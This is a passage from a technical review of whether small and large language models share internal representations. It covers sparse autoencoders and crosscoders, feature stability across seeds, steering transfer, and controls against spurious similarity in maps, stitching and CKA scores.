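This amounts to applying the probe law to every row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the steering law to every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

The resulting SAE for Medium needs no further training, but its features, however many there are, span at most 768 of Medium's 1,024 dimensions because the upward map reaches no more than that. The encoder likewise discards at least 256 dimensions. If Medium represents a concept only in those dimensions, the SAE can neither detect nor reconstruct it. The SAE also has no feature for a concept that GPT-2 lacks, even if Medium's direction for that concept lies within the 768 dimensions.

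Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variance the carried SAEs failed to explain, and how much the loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation. The last column below shows how much the loss rises when the larger model's activations go down and back up through the same maps without an SAE:

| Models | Unexplained variance, original SAE | Unexplained variance, carried SAE | Added loss, original SAE | Added loss, carried SAE | Added loss, maps alone |
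|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to 160m | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 to Medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

On Gemma, the unexplained variance doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. Chen and colleagues offer the limit on dimensions as a partial explanation. For GPT-2 it can't explain much of the added loss, because the maps alone have the same limit and add only 0.04. GPT-2's SAE also does little harm on GPT-2's own activations. Only the combination adds a lot of loss, so Medium's mapped activations probably contain something that its later layers need and GPT-2's dictionary doesn't cover. This fits the earlier suspicion that the downward map stores information in directions that GPT-2 hardly uses. In the Gemma pair, the loss from the carried SAE is about the sum of the losses from the original SAE and the maps, so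 the smaller model's dictionary seems to suit the larger model better there.

An SAE carried over from a smaller model is a poor substitute for one trained on the larger model, but it is a good starting point for training. On Pythia-160m, a carried SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less compute than an SAE that started from random weights. This saving accounts for the compute used to fit the maps, about 1% of a full training run, but assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. Training that SAE takes about two thirds as much compute as training the larger one, which is more than the method saves, so the method reduces total compute only when both SAEs are wanted. The advantage should also shrink in longer runs, because in the curves that Chen and colleagues fitted for Pythia and GPT-2, the error falls more slowly with compute after a carried start than after a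 random one.

During this further training, the carried features moved less from their initial directions than randomly initialised features did, which suggests they were already useful in the larger model. An SAE trained on that model from scratch might still have found different features, because the features an SAE learns depend partly on its initialisation.

### The same model, different features

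A more direct test is to train an SAE on each model separately and look for matching features. Lan, Torr and colleagues tried this in 2024, pairing features whose activations correlated. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that the features of different language models span similar spaces. Son and colleagues later used a similar approach to compare the layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

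Comparing models through SAEs is difficult because two SAEs can find different features even in the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. So if a feature in one model's SAE has no match in another's, that is weak evidence that the models differ.

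Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. All the runs used the same activations in the same order. For each feature of one SAE, with direction $d_i$, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr\}$$

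About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The 52% is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable. About 8% of features were still unstable after longer training, on 10 billion tokens. In the same experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, so the stability depends on what GPT-2 has learned.

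Unstable features matter less than you would expect from their number. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and many responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that SAEs trained with different seeds often learn the same subspace but divide it into different features. If several features lie in one plane, many sets of directions can describe the plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set an SAE learns. In a simulation with 32 dimensions, they created 80 features with independent directions and 20 that lay in a common plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

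In GPT-2, the main directions among one SAE's unstable features captured most of the variation among another SAE's unstable features, nearly as much as that SAE's own main directions did. The team measured the effective dimension of this subspace as about 450 to 500, out of 768. Even a random subspace with 475 dimensions would capture 62% of the squared length of an average direction, so some of the overlap would be expected by chance. Better evidence is that a linear classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions worked about as well on other SAEs, which means that the instability occurs in consistent parts of the space.

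Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost no unstable features in their SAEs with a ReLU function and a sparsity penalty, but these explained less of the variance than SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active. Paulo and Belrose also found the ReLU type more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the separate encoder and decoder, which allow many equivalent solutions, and reports that aligning the two during training improves agreement between seeds. It also reports that an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, had seemed stable only because the runs shared their initial weights.

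Two SAEs can also reconstruct activations about equally well with different features. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. Training on 50 million tokens gave reconstruction close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but in one type of SAE only 29% of the features closely matched. With 5 million tokens, 2% did. In two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper, the feature has the same number in both SAEs, so the training runs probably shared their initial weights. Runs with different seeds might agree even less.

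Different seeds don't account for all of the mismatch between models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and looked for each feature's best match in another model. The median correlation between matched features was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model with different seeds. Much of the difference between these correlations probably comes from differences between the models.

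### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. It is an SAE that reads the activations of two models together and gives each feature $i$ a single strength $f_i$ but a separate direction in each model:

$$h_A \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad h_B \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

Training minimises the two squared errors plus a penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \bigl(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\bigr)$$

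which keeps most features inactive and shrinks any direction that a model doesn't need. A feature counts as shared if its two directions have similar lengths, and as specific to one model if the other direction is close to zero.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, tried this on two small transformers that they had trained separately. One was an ordinary transformer and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. The standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had cosine similarities near zero. The coordinates of separately trained models don't correspond, so these low similarities are not evidence against sharing, although the team took them as a sign that the method overestimates it.

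A better reason for doubt is that the crosscoder's encoder takes activations from both models at once, so one model might largely determine when a feature is active even though the feature also has a direction in the other. Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE so that it can also work with one model alone. They trained it on activations from about 85% of the way through four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each. Because the models are similar in size, the experiment tests sharing between model families more than between sizes.

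Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature number 500, for example, is supposed to mean the same thing in all of them. The models use different tokenizers, so the team aligned stretches of tokens that spell out the same text and used the activations at the end of each stretch. Model $m$'s encoder computes a vector $a_m$ with the strengths of 32,768 features, of which the SAE keeps 128. For half of the training, all four models keep the same 128, the ones with the highest totals in

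$$\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}$$

Dividing by the length stops models with large activations from dominating the choice. In an earlier run without this step, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total. For the other half of training, the strengths from one randomly chosen model determine the 128 features for all four models. Each decoder learns to rebuild its own model's activation both from that model's strengths and from those of the other three.

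SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average when each model was used alone. Dedicated SAEs for the four models explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary kept 96.6% of their performance. The strengths of a shared feature in two models had a median correlation of 0.785, compared with the 0.428 that Ognev and colleagues got by matching separate SAEs on the same text.

### Does joint training create the agreement?

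Some of the agreement comes from the training, which directly rewards it by requiring one model's activations to be rebuilt from another's feature strengths. When Ognev and colleagues dropped this requirement in a smaller experiment, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, while each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changed.

Selecting features jointly also inflates the correlation, because each feature is then active in all the models or in none. With SPARC, an earlier method, the median correlation was 0.94 with joint selection and zero when features were selected separately for each model. That drop exaggerates the difference between the models, since they still matched on a core of common features, but the joint figure alone would have been very misleading. SharedSAE's median fell only from 0.90 to 0.785.

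In the single-model test, each encoder reads only its own model's activations and chooses its own 128 features, on text that the SAE has not seen. On average, the four encoders had 59 of their 128 features in common, compared with about 3 by chance. An encoder that reads only Gemma has no access to Qwen's activations, so both models' activations must contain the information that determines these shared features. The correlation remained at 0.72 on Wikipedia, which the SAE was not trained on.

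The test can't show that each model would produce the same features if someone analysed it separately. Each row of an encoder is a probe, and joint training gives the four probes for a feature a common target, so they will agree whenever all four models contain the information in a readable form. Having the same readable information is the weakest of the five levels of sharing, although the good reconstruction also shows that the features describe most of the variation in each model.

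Ognev and colleagues also replaced one model's activations with activations decoded from another model's feature strengths. They scored the target model's predictions on a scale where 0 means as bad as with an average activation and 1 means as good as with the real one. The other model's features scored 0.94 on average and the target's own features scored 0.95 to 0.97, so the target's later layers can use most of what the other model's features provide. However, the target's full next-token distribution differed from the original about twice as much with the other model's features as with its own.

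In a steering check, the team chose 12 labelled features and added each model's own directions for them as it continued 16 prompts. A language model, given no information about the steering, judged whether each text expressed the concept. At a moderate strength, steering raised the share of texts that did by 16 to 22 percentage points, with little loss of coherence. At twice that strength, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but the texts became noticeably less coherent. Steering with random features changed the share by at most 4 points. Features for geological strata and for writing in capitals worked in all four models, but features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not work in any.

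This shows that one feature number can steer several models toward the same concept, though its effects may not be identical. Ognev and colleagues listed the 30 tokens that each feature promoted most in each model. Typically, only 19% of the tokens overlapped between two models, but this understates the agreement in meaning. For example, the feature for geological strata promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with related meanings in Qwen. The team describes the functional agreement as partial.

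### Attaching new models and reusing labels

A new model can be added to an existing dictionary without changing it. Ognev and colleagues freeze the original encoders and decoders, which fixes the meaning of every feature, and train only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. Half of the time, the original models determine which features are active, and the new decoder learns to reconstruct the new model's activation from them. The other half of the time, the new model determines the active features. When Qwen3.5-2B was used alone, the dictionary explained 78% of the variance in its activations if training had included this second half, and only 35% if it had not.

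The team tested this by training a dictionary on three of the four models and attaching the fourth, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. On average, the attached models explained 98% as much variance as dedicated SAEs trained for a similarly short time. Their features correlated with those of the original models as strongly as in the jointly trained dictionary.

The attached model's encoder still learns from the others' choices, so this result doesn't fully answer the worry about training. In a simpler comparison from the same experiment, the team left Gemma out of the dictionary's training, fitted a linear map from Gemma's activations to Qwen's, and then applied Qwen's encoder. This kept only 69% of a dedicated SAE's explained variance, but the features still had a median correlation of 0.72 with those of the other two models. Gemma had no influence on the dictionary,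 and the map was trained only to predict Qwen's activations, so joint training can't have created most of this agreement. However, a dictionary trained on three models may favour features that most models have.

Sharing a dictionary also saves the work of labelling features separately for each model. For each of 90 features, the team wrote four labels, one from each model's strongest examples. All four labels named the same concept for 88 of the features. The 90 features came from a pool the team had selected for wide use and high correlation, so they aren't typical of the dictionary.

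In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) reused the labels from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 16,000 features, without training a new SAE. They ran the same 500,000 texts through Gemma and a new model, recorded the highest value of each feature or coordinate in each text, and fitted a Procrustes map between the two sets of values. The map turns any labelled feature, such as one for chess, into a direction in the new model.

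The team also steered GPT-2 this way, using ten concepts. At the best strength for each concept, steering closed 24% of the gap between the usual share of outputs about the concept and 100%, compared with about 1% for random directions. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, steering single layers closed 27 to 55% of the gap, and steering several layers together closed 85%. Gemma's labels can therefore be used to steer GPT-2, a much older model from another developer, but the effect is modest.

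Ordinary linear regression closed only 3% of the gap in GPT-2, even though it is more flexible than a rotation. This is probably because Puri and colleagues use the same vector to find a concept and to steer toward it, although the probe law and the steering law give different vectors under regression. When Ognev and colleagues connected models to their dictionary with a separate map in each direction, regression did better than the Procrustes map.

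## How much of the similarity comes from the method

A comparison can make two models look alike even when they have nothing in common. Training one sparse autoencoder on several models creates some of the agreement between its features, and maps between models, model stitching and similarity scores can mislead in similar ways. The best check is to run the same procedure on something that can't contain real sharing, such as random numbers, mismatched texts or an untrained network, and see what score it gives.

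### Maps that fit noise

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 on 500 texts, keeps one activation vector from each, and fits a linear map from these vectors to 500 random numbers, one per text. The map has 768 weights and only 500 numbers to match, so it can match them all exactly if the vectors are linearly independent. The same is true for each of GPT-2 Medium's 1,024 coordinates, so a linear map from GPT-2 would fit perfectly even if noise replaced Medium's activations.

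More texts help, but slowly. When the target is noise, a least-squares map from $p$ coordinates explains on average this share of the variance on the $n$ texts used to fit it:

$$R^2 = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

With 1,536 texts, twice the number of coordinates, the map still explains half the variance of pure noise:

| Texts used to fit the map | Noise explained on those texts | Noise explained on new texts |
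|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | Below 0% |
| 1,536 | 50% | −100% |
| 7,680 | 10% | −11% |
| 76,800 | 1% | −1% |

The last column assumes normally distributed activations. A negative value means the map does worse than always guessing the average. With 1,536 texts, the map's squared error on new texts is about twice that of guessing the average.

Testing on new text therefore exposes this kind of overfitting. The new text should come from different documents, because neighbouring tokens in one passage have similar activations. Testing on new text mattered for Sadeghi and Becker's maps because they had only 12,800 activations to fit a map from Llama's 4,096 coordinates, so few that an unpenalised map would explain 32% of pure noise. They measured the fit on new sentences, so overfitting can't have inflated it. Chen and colleagues had up to 92 million tokens for GPT-2's 768 coordinates, which makes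 overfitting negligible.

A map from one model's activations to another's can score well even on new text while ignoring its input. Activations often have a large component in common, whatever the text, so a map that always outputs the average activation can have a high cosine similarity to the true activations if the researcher doesn't subtract the average first. To detect this, a researcher can pair each activation from the first model with the second model's activation on a different text, fit the map again and score it in the same way. The new score measures how much of the original score comes from the method.

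Shuffling the texts also destroys some real but trivial agreement. Both models' activations encode the current token, which alone makes them partly predictable from each other. *Linear operators between language model families* first predicts the target model's activations from the current token, then counts only what the source model adds. By this stricter measure, a map from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2 explained 44% of the variance on web text like that used to fit it, 39% on Wikipedia and only 17% on computer code, so a good result on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

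A map fitted on the texts that define a concept can carry the concept's mean difference even if the models share nothing, as with Huang and colleagues' maps. Testing on new texts about the same concept doesn't fully solve this, because the map has already been fitted to where the target model puts that concept. Fitting the map on text about other things does solve it, but if that text never touches on the concept, the map may fail to carry a direction the models do share, as in the example of a Danish direction and a map fitted only on English. Ordinary text that wasn't selected for the concept is a reasonable compromise.

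### Stitches that find their own solution

The result of a stitching test depends heavily on how the researcher trains the stitch, though the test seems safer than a similarity score because the combined model has to work. If the training adjusts the stitch until the combined model gives correct answers, the stitch can pass on any activations that produce those answers, including ones that the second model would never produce by itself.

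Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, came across this problem in small ResNets, a type of image classifier. They trained 16 versions of different depths on CIFAR-10 and stitched every layer of each network into every layer of the others. A layer worked with nearly every layer at the same or an earlier relative depth in the receiving network, although they had expected it to fit only one or two layers at a similar depth.

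Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. The later layers of the first network might still contain everything the receiving network needs, since it only has to identify the class of the picture. Or the stitch might be "hacking" the receiving network with unnatural activations that happen to trigger the right answer. They measured how far the stitched activations were from normal ones, but the differences weren't clear enough to decide between the two.

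Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found strong evidence of unnatural activations. They compared stitches trained on the task with stitches trained by direct matching, which makes the mapped activations as close as possible to the second network's own. They used ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. As a basic check, they looked for the most similar layer within the same network, which should be the layer itself. They also looked for the corresponding layer in a network trained from different random weights:

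| Method | Same layer, ResNet | Same layer, transformer | Corresponding layer, ResNet | Corresponding layer, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Random guessing | 13% | 8% | 13% | 8% |

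Training stitches on the task often made a layer seem more similar to another layer than to itself. The training started from the direct-matching solution, which does not have this problem, so training must have caused it. Balogh and Jelasity also trained detectors to recognise each layer's normal activations. In most cases, the detectors could almost perfectly distinguish these from the activations produced by task-trained stitches, although the stitched networks were highly accurate.

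Chen and colleagues trained their maps between GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium by direct matching, which avoids this problem. But in the table, direct matching between separately trained transformers, scored by accuracy, found the corresponding layer only slightly more often than guessing. The low loss of the stitch from layer 6 of GPT-2 to layer 10 of Medium is therefore weak evidence that these two layers correspond. A stitch trained on the task is still useful for negative results, because if even that much freedom isn't enough to make two networks work together, they probably differ in some important way.

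### Stitches between networks that use different cues

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed that stitching can succeed even when two networks have no relevant information in common. They trained one image classifier on plain patches of colour and another on greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They then assigned a digit to each colour and trained a stitch from the first network to the second, using only the colour patches. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with 99% for the digit classifier on real digits.

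Smith and colleagues got similar results with harder tasks. They joined an ImageNet classifier, trained on photographs of objects, to the last layer of a network that recognises bird songs. The combination sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on its own task. They also replaced the first network with clusters of random numbers, one for each class. An ImageNet classifier assigned at least 97% of these to the intended class from the third of six stitching points onwards.

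An affine map can send ten points in a large space to almost any ten other points, for the same reason that a linear map can match 500 random numbers. If the first network gathers each class into a tight cluster, the stitch only has to send each cluster to a place that the second network assigns to the right class. Smith and colleagues also think clustering is the main explanation, and they found that accuracy fell when they spread out the random clusters. They reject the idea that these networks could be compatible because they share a model of reality.

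The result applies less directly to GPT-2, which assigns probabilities to 50,257 tokens in a huge variety of contexts. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that if two representations contain the same information for a detailed task, they also contain the same information for any coarser version of that task. The reverse doesn't hold, so success with ten classes implies little about more detailed tasks.

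Almudévar and Ortega also explain why two representations are equivalent only if stitching works in both directions. A layer's input can always replace its output if the stitch can be the layer itself, but the output can't replace the input if the layer has discarded information. For GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, reporting only the upward stitch would have hidden how much worse the predictions are with the downward one.

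In a reply to Smith's team, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) found that direct matching can still make networks that rely on different cues look similar. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with an added coloured pixel that indicated the class, and it came to rely almost entirely on the pixel. They then stitched it into an ordinary classifier, using pictures that contained the pixel. Every method they used to train the stitch, including direct matching, made the later layers of the two networks look similar. If the pixel for "cat" always appears with a cat, a map can turn one network's response to the pixel into the other's response to the cat.

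Their solution is to adjust random noise until it produces nearly the same activation in the first network as a real picture does. They then train the stitch to reproduce the second network's response to the noise, and test it on real pictures. If both networks are insensitive to the same details, the noise and the picture also have the same effect on the second network, and the stitch works. For the classifier that relied on the pixel, similarity fell to chance level. It fell less between two ordinary classifiers trained from different random weights.

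Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Language models would need a different way to create such inputs, because one can't change a token by a small amount. For sentiment, a simpler precaution is to test on texts where sentiment and the features that usually accompany it don't occur together. If negative reviews usually contain swear words, for example, a map could connect one model's direction for swearing to another's direction for negative sentiment. Testing on negative reviews without swear words would reveal this mistake.

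### Wider and deeper models score higher

Similarity scores have a problem much like overfitting. Gröger and colleagues show that when two sets of activations are unrelated, with widths $d_X$ and $d_Y$ and all coordinates independent with variance 1, the squared covariances between their coordinates still add up on average to

$$\frac{d_X d_Y}{n-1}$$

for $n$ texts. CKA is based on this sum, so it isn't zero for unrelated activations either. For normally distributed noise it is approximately

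$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d_X\, d_Y}{(n+d_X)(n+d_Y)}}$$

With 1,024 texts, random noise of the same widths as GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium has a CKA of 0.46. At the widths of GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, the score is 0.58, so a researcher who compared the two might conclude from noise alone that larger models converge. With 100,000 texts, both scores would be below 0.02. The noise scores are worst cases, because real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions and behave as if they were narrower. But Gröger and colleagues prove that with a fixed number of texts, adding more coordinates of the same kind pushes CKA towards 1 whatever the true similarity, so the problem also affects models that really do share something.

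This problem barely affects mutual nearest-neighbour scores. Two unrelated models share $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours on average, regardless of width, so the neighbour scores that Wolfram and Schein reported all have the same baseline.

Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium have 288 pairs of layers, while GPT-2 Large and XL have 1,728. If the scores were independent and varied only by chance, the highest would be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average for the smaller pair of models and 3.4 for the larger pair. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real difference is smaller, but deeper models still have more chances of a high score.

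Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together, using permutations:

1. Calculate the score $s$ in the usual way, including any search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the texts for one of the models, using the same order for all its layers, so that each activation has the wrong partner.
3. Repeat the whole calculation, including the search, on the shuffled data.
4. Do this several hundred times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.

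The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.48 becomes (0.60 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48), or about 0.23. A perfect score stays at 1, and any score that shuffled data could easily produce becomes 0.

Other choices can also create a trend with model size. In one experiment, *Linear operators between language model families* used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters as sources and kept the 768 directions of greatest variance in each. The fit fell from 0.580 to 0.547 as the source grew. But 768 directions contain nearly all the variance of the smallest model and only about three quarters of the largest one's. When the experiment kept the same share of variance in every model, the fit instead rose with source size, from 0.512 to 0.572.

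### The dispute over the Platonic hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration to the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on a shared model of reality. They compared 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model, on 1,024 captioned images. The widest representations had eight times as many coordinates as there were samples, so a large correction was likely.

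Before calibration, CKA rose with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45. For a similarity score based on the Procrustes map, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models therefore share more nearest neighbours with vision models, but there is much less evidence that the overall geometry converges. The team proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that only neighbourhoods converge. This is a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same geometry also have the same neighbours.

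*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things, since mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that ignores distances, the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. After calibration, all 204 pairs still shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with capability, as neighbour overlap did.

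The paper then gives each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its distance differs between the two models. As the weighting became stricter, the scores fell from about 85% of their original value to 6%, at nearly the same rate for the local and global measures. Stricter weights can only lower a score, so some of this drop is inevitable. The scores also rose less steeply with capability, which is better evidence than the drop itself. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

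The local part of this conclusion is better supported than the global part. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The spanning-tree measure is therefore partly local, which may help explain its correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues partly defended the original hypothesis. They show that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. But they don't defend the original evidence, which comes from neighbour overlap. Neighbour overlap is near the bottom of their ordering of similarity criteria, while the hypothesis is about the strongest kind of agreement.

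Calibrating a maximum could hide real agreement. Suppose one pair of layers has a score of 0.55 and a noise threshold of 0.50, because its variance is spread over many directions. Another pair has a score of 0.45 and a threshold of only 0.05. Calibrated separately, they would get 0.10 and 0.42. But the highest raw score is 0.55, and the highest score in shuffled data is usually about 0.50, so the calibrated maximum is only 0.10. Calibrating every pair before taking the maximum would avoid this, but Gröger and colleagues found that it inflates the scores of unrelated models again. It would be better to choose the layers on one set of texts and calibrate the score on another.

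The dispute shows that raw CKA scores from a thousand texts are poor evidence that larger models are more alike. It doesn't settle whether GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium have the same geometry, since every pair compared includes a vision model. Two language models trained on the same text could have similar distances even if vision and language models don't.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Random numbers and shuffled texts show how much similarity a method produces when two sets of activations are unrelated. These baselines can't separate similarity due to training from similarity due to shared architecture, so researchers also need to test models with the same architecture and random weights.

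Even in an untrained GPT-2, two texts with many words in common tend to have similar activations, because every token has its own random vector. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that in untrained transformers the activations for different texts also become more alike from layer to layer. So a high cosine similarity between texts needn't come from training. CKA subtracts the average activation, which removes much of this effect, but *Convergence Without Understanding* still found higher CKA between untrained language models than between trained ones.

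Training can replace the similarity present before training with similarity of another kind, and the two kinds can't be told apart from a single score. Subtracting the untrained models' score from the trained models' score therefore doesn't measure how much similarity was learned. Untrained models are more useful for checking whether a specific result, such as the transfer of a sentiment direction, depends on training.

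Even an untrained source model might pass such a test. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the difference between the mean activations on positive and negative reviews is roughly a sum of random vectors for words like "great" minus a sum of random vectors for words like "terrible". A map fitted from this model to a trained GPT-2 Medium would turn the random vector of each common word into something like Medium's average activation at that word. It would therefore turn the difference into a vector that points from Medium's negative words to its positive ones. This vector could well steer Medium, even though the information about sentiment would come entirely from the labels and from Medium.

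The usual control, sending a random direction through the same map, wouldn't detect this because a random direction isn't built from positive and negative words, but repeating the transfer with an untrained source would. The effect may be small, since 768 coordinates can't fully separate 50,257 tokens. Testing on words not used to define the direction would also help, because random vectors don't generalise to new words.

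In comparisons with untrained models, most of the success of maps and stitches has depended on training. In *Linear operators between language model families*, the map from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2 explained 44% of the variance not explained by the current token's identity, but only 4% when Qwen had random weights. In the same project, replacing the output of one GPT-2 attention head with a prediction from Qwen's activations preserved 98% of the head's effect when Qwen was trained and 9% when its weights were random.

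To check whether a stitch is too powerful, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring how much the stitch itself has learned by stitching from a randomly initialised network. Hernandez and colleagues did this with their ResNets. Accuracy was mostly low, so their trained networks must have contributed something essential, even though the stitches didn't match corresponding layers. The exceptions were near the ends of the networks. For example, the first layers of an untrained network change a picture so little that a stitch can undo the change.

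For GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, the equivalent test would fit a map from layer 6 of an untrained GPT-2 to layer 10 of the trained Medium, then run Medium's remaining layers on the mapped output. The loss would almost certainly be far above the 3.08 of the trained pair. The gap would show how much GPT-2's training contributes beyond the identity of the tokens.

### Controls for a comparison across sizes

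A convincing claim that a small and a large model share a concept direction needs these controls:

- **New text:** Fit the map on ordinary text, and test it on other documents and on at least one other kind of text.
- **Mismatched pairs:** Repeat the whole procedure with the texts shuffled for one model, including any search for the best layer.
- **New concepts and words:** Keep texts chosen for the concept out of the fitting data, and test on words that didn't help to define the direction.
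- **Separated cues:** Include texts in which the concept appears without its usual companions.
- **Direct matching both ways:** Train stitches to match activations instead of answers, and report the results in both directions.
- **Equal conditions across sizes:** Use the same number of texts for every pair of models, and calibrate each score for width and depth.
- **Untrained source:** Repeat the transfer from a model with the same architecture and random weights.

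## Does a shared representation mean a shared computation?

Suppose a sentiment direction from GPT-2 passed all of these controls and steered GPT-2 Medium as well as Medium's own direction does. It would be tempting to conclude that the two models process sentiment in the same way, and that transformers of all sizes use the same methods. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A direction carried from a small model keeps its effect in a larger one.
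2. The larger model's later layers therefore use the direction in the same role as the small model's later layers do.
3. If a direction has the same role in both models, the same mechanism produces and uses it.
4. Transformers of different sizes therefore follow general computational strategies.

The representation is only partly shared, since the mean differences that Sadeghi and Becker transferred between models kept 44 to 93% of their effect. Even a direction that kept all of its effect wouldn't guarantee that the models share a computation.

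### From the same effect to the same role

Steering experiments usually report an average over many texts, and two models can have the same average even if their later layers use a representation differently. In the earlier example of film and restaurant reviews, $s$ is the sentiment and $t$ is 1 for a film and −1 for a restaurant. Suppose model A's later layers turn sentiment into a difference of $2s$ between the logits of "great" and "terrible" for both kinds of review. Model B's later layers compute $2(1+t)s$ instead, which is $4s$ for films and zero for restaurants. On a test with equal numbers of both, raising $s$ by one unit raises the logit difference by 2 on average in either model. Reporting the effect separately for each kind of review would show that B uses the direction only for films.

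Stitching has a similar weakness. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) points out that a successful stitch doesn't show that two models do a task the same way. For example, the stitch may use directions that the first model's own later layers ignore.

Grant's alternative is to swap information between the models. The method learns a rotation for each model, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, that gathers the information relevant to the model's behaviour into a few coordinates. For models of equal width, one can then overwrite those coordinates in B with the values from A:

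$$h_B \;\leftarrow\; Q_B^{-1}\bigl[(I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\bigr]$$

The matrix $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The same rotations must also work for swaps from B to A and within each model.

Grant tested this on small networks that count symbols and then respond the same number of times. If A has counted three symbols and B has counted five, B should respond three times after the swap. Other networks learned to respond with the count's remainder after division by four, or with the count rounded to a multiple of three. The swaps showed that recurrent networks can encode numbers differently depending on the task.

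A successful swap is better evidence of a common role than steering is, because the second model has to give the specific answer that follows from the first model's information. The swap still doesn't show how either model computed its count.

### From the same role to the same mechanism

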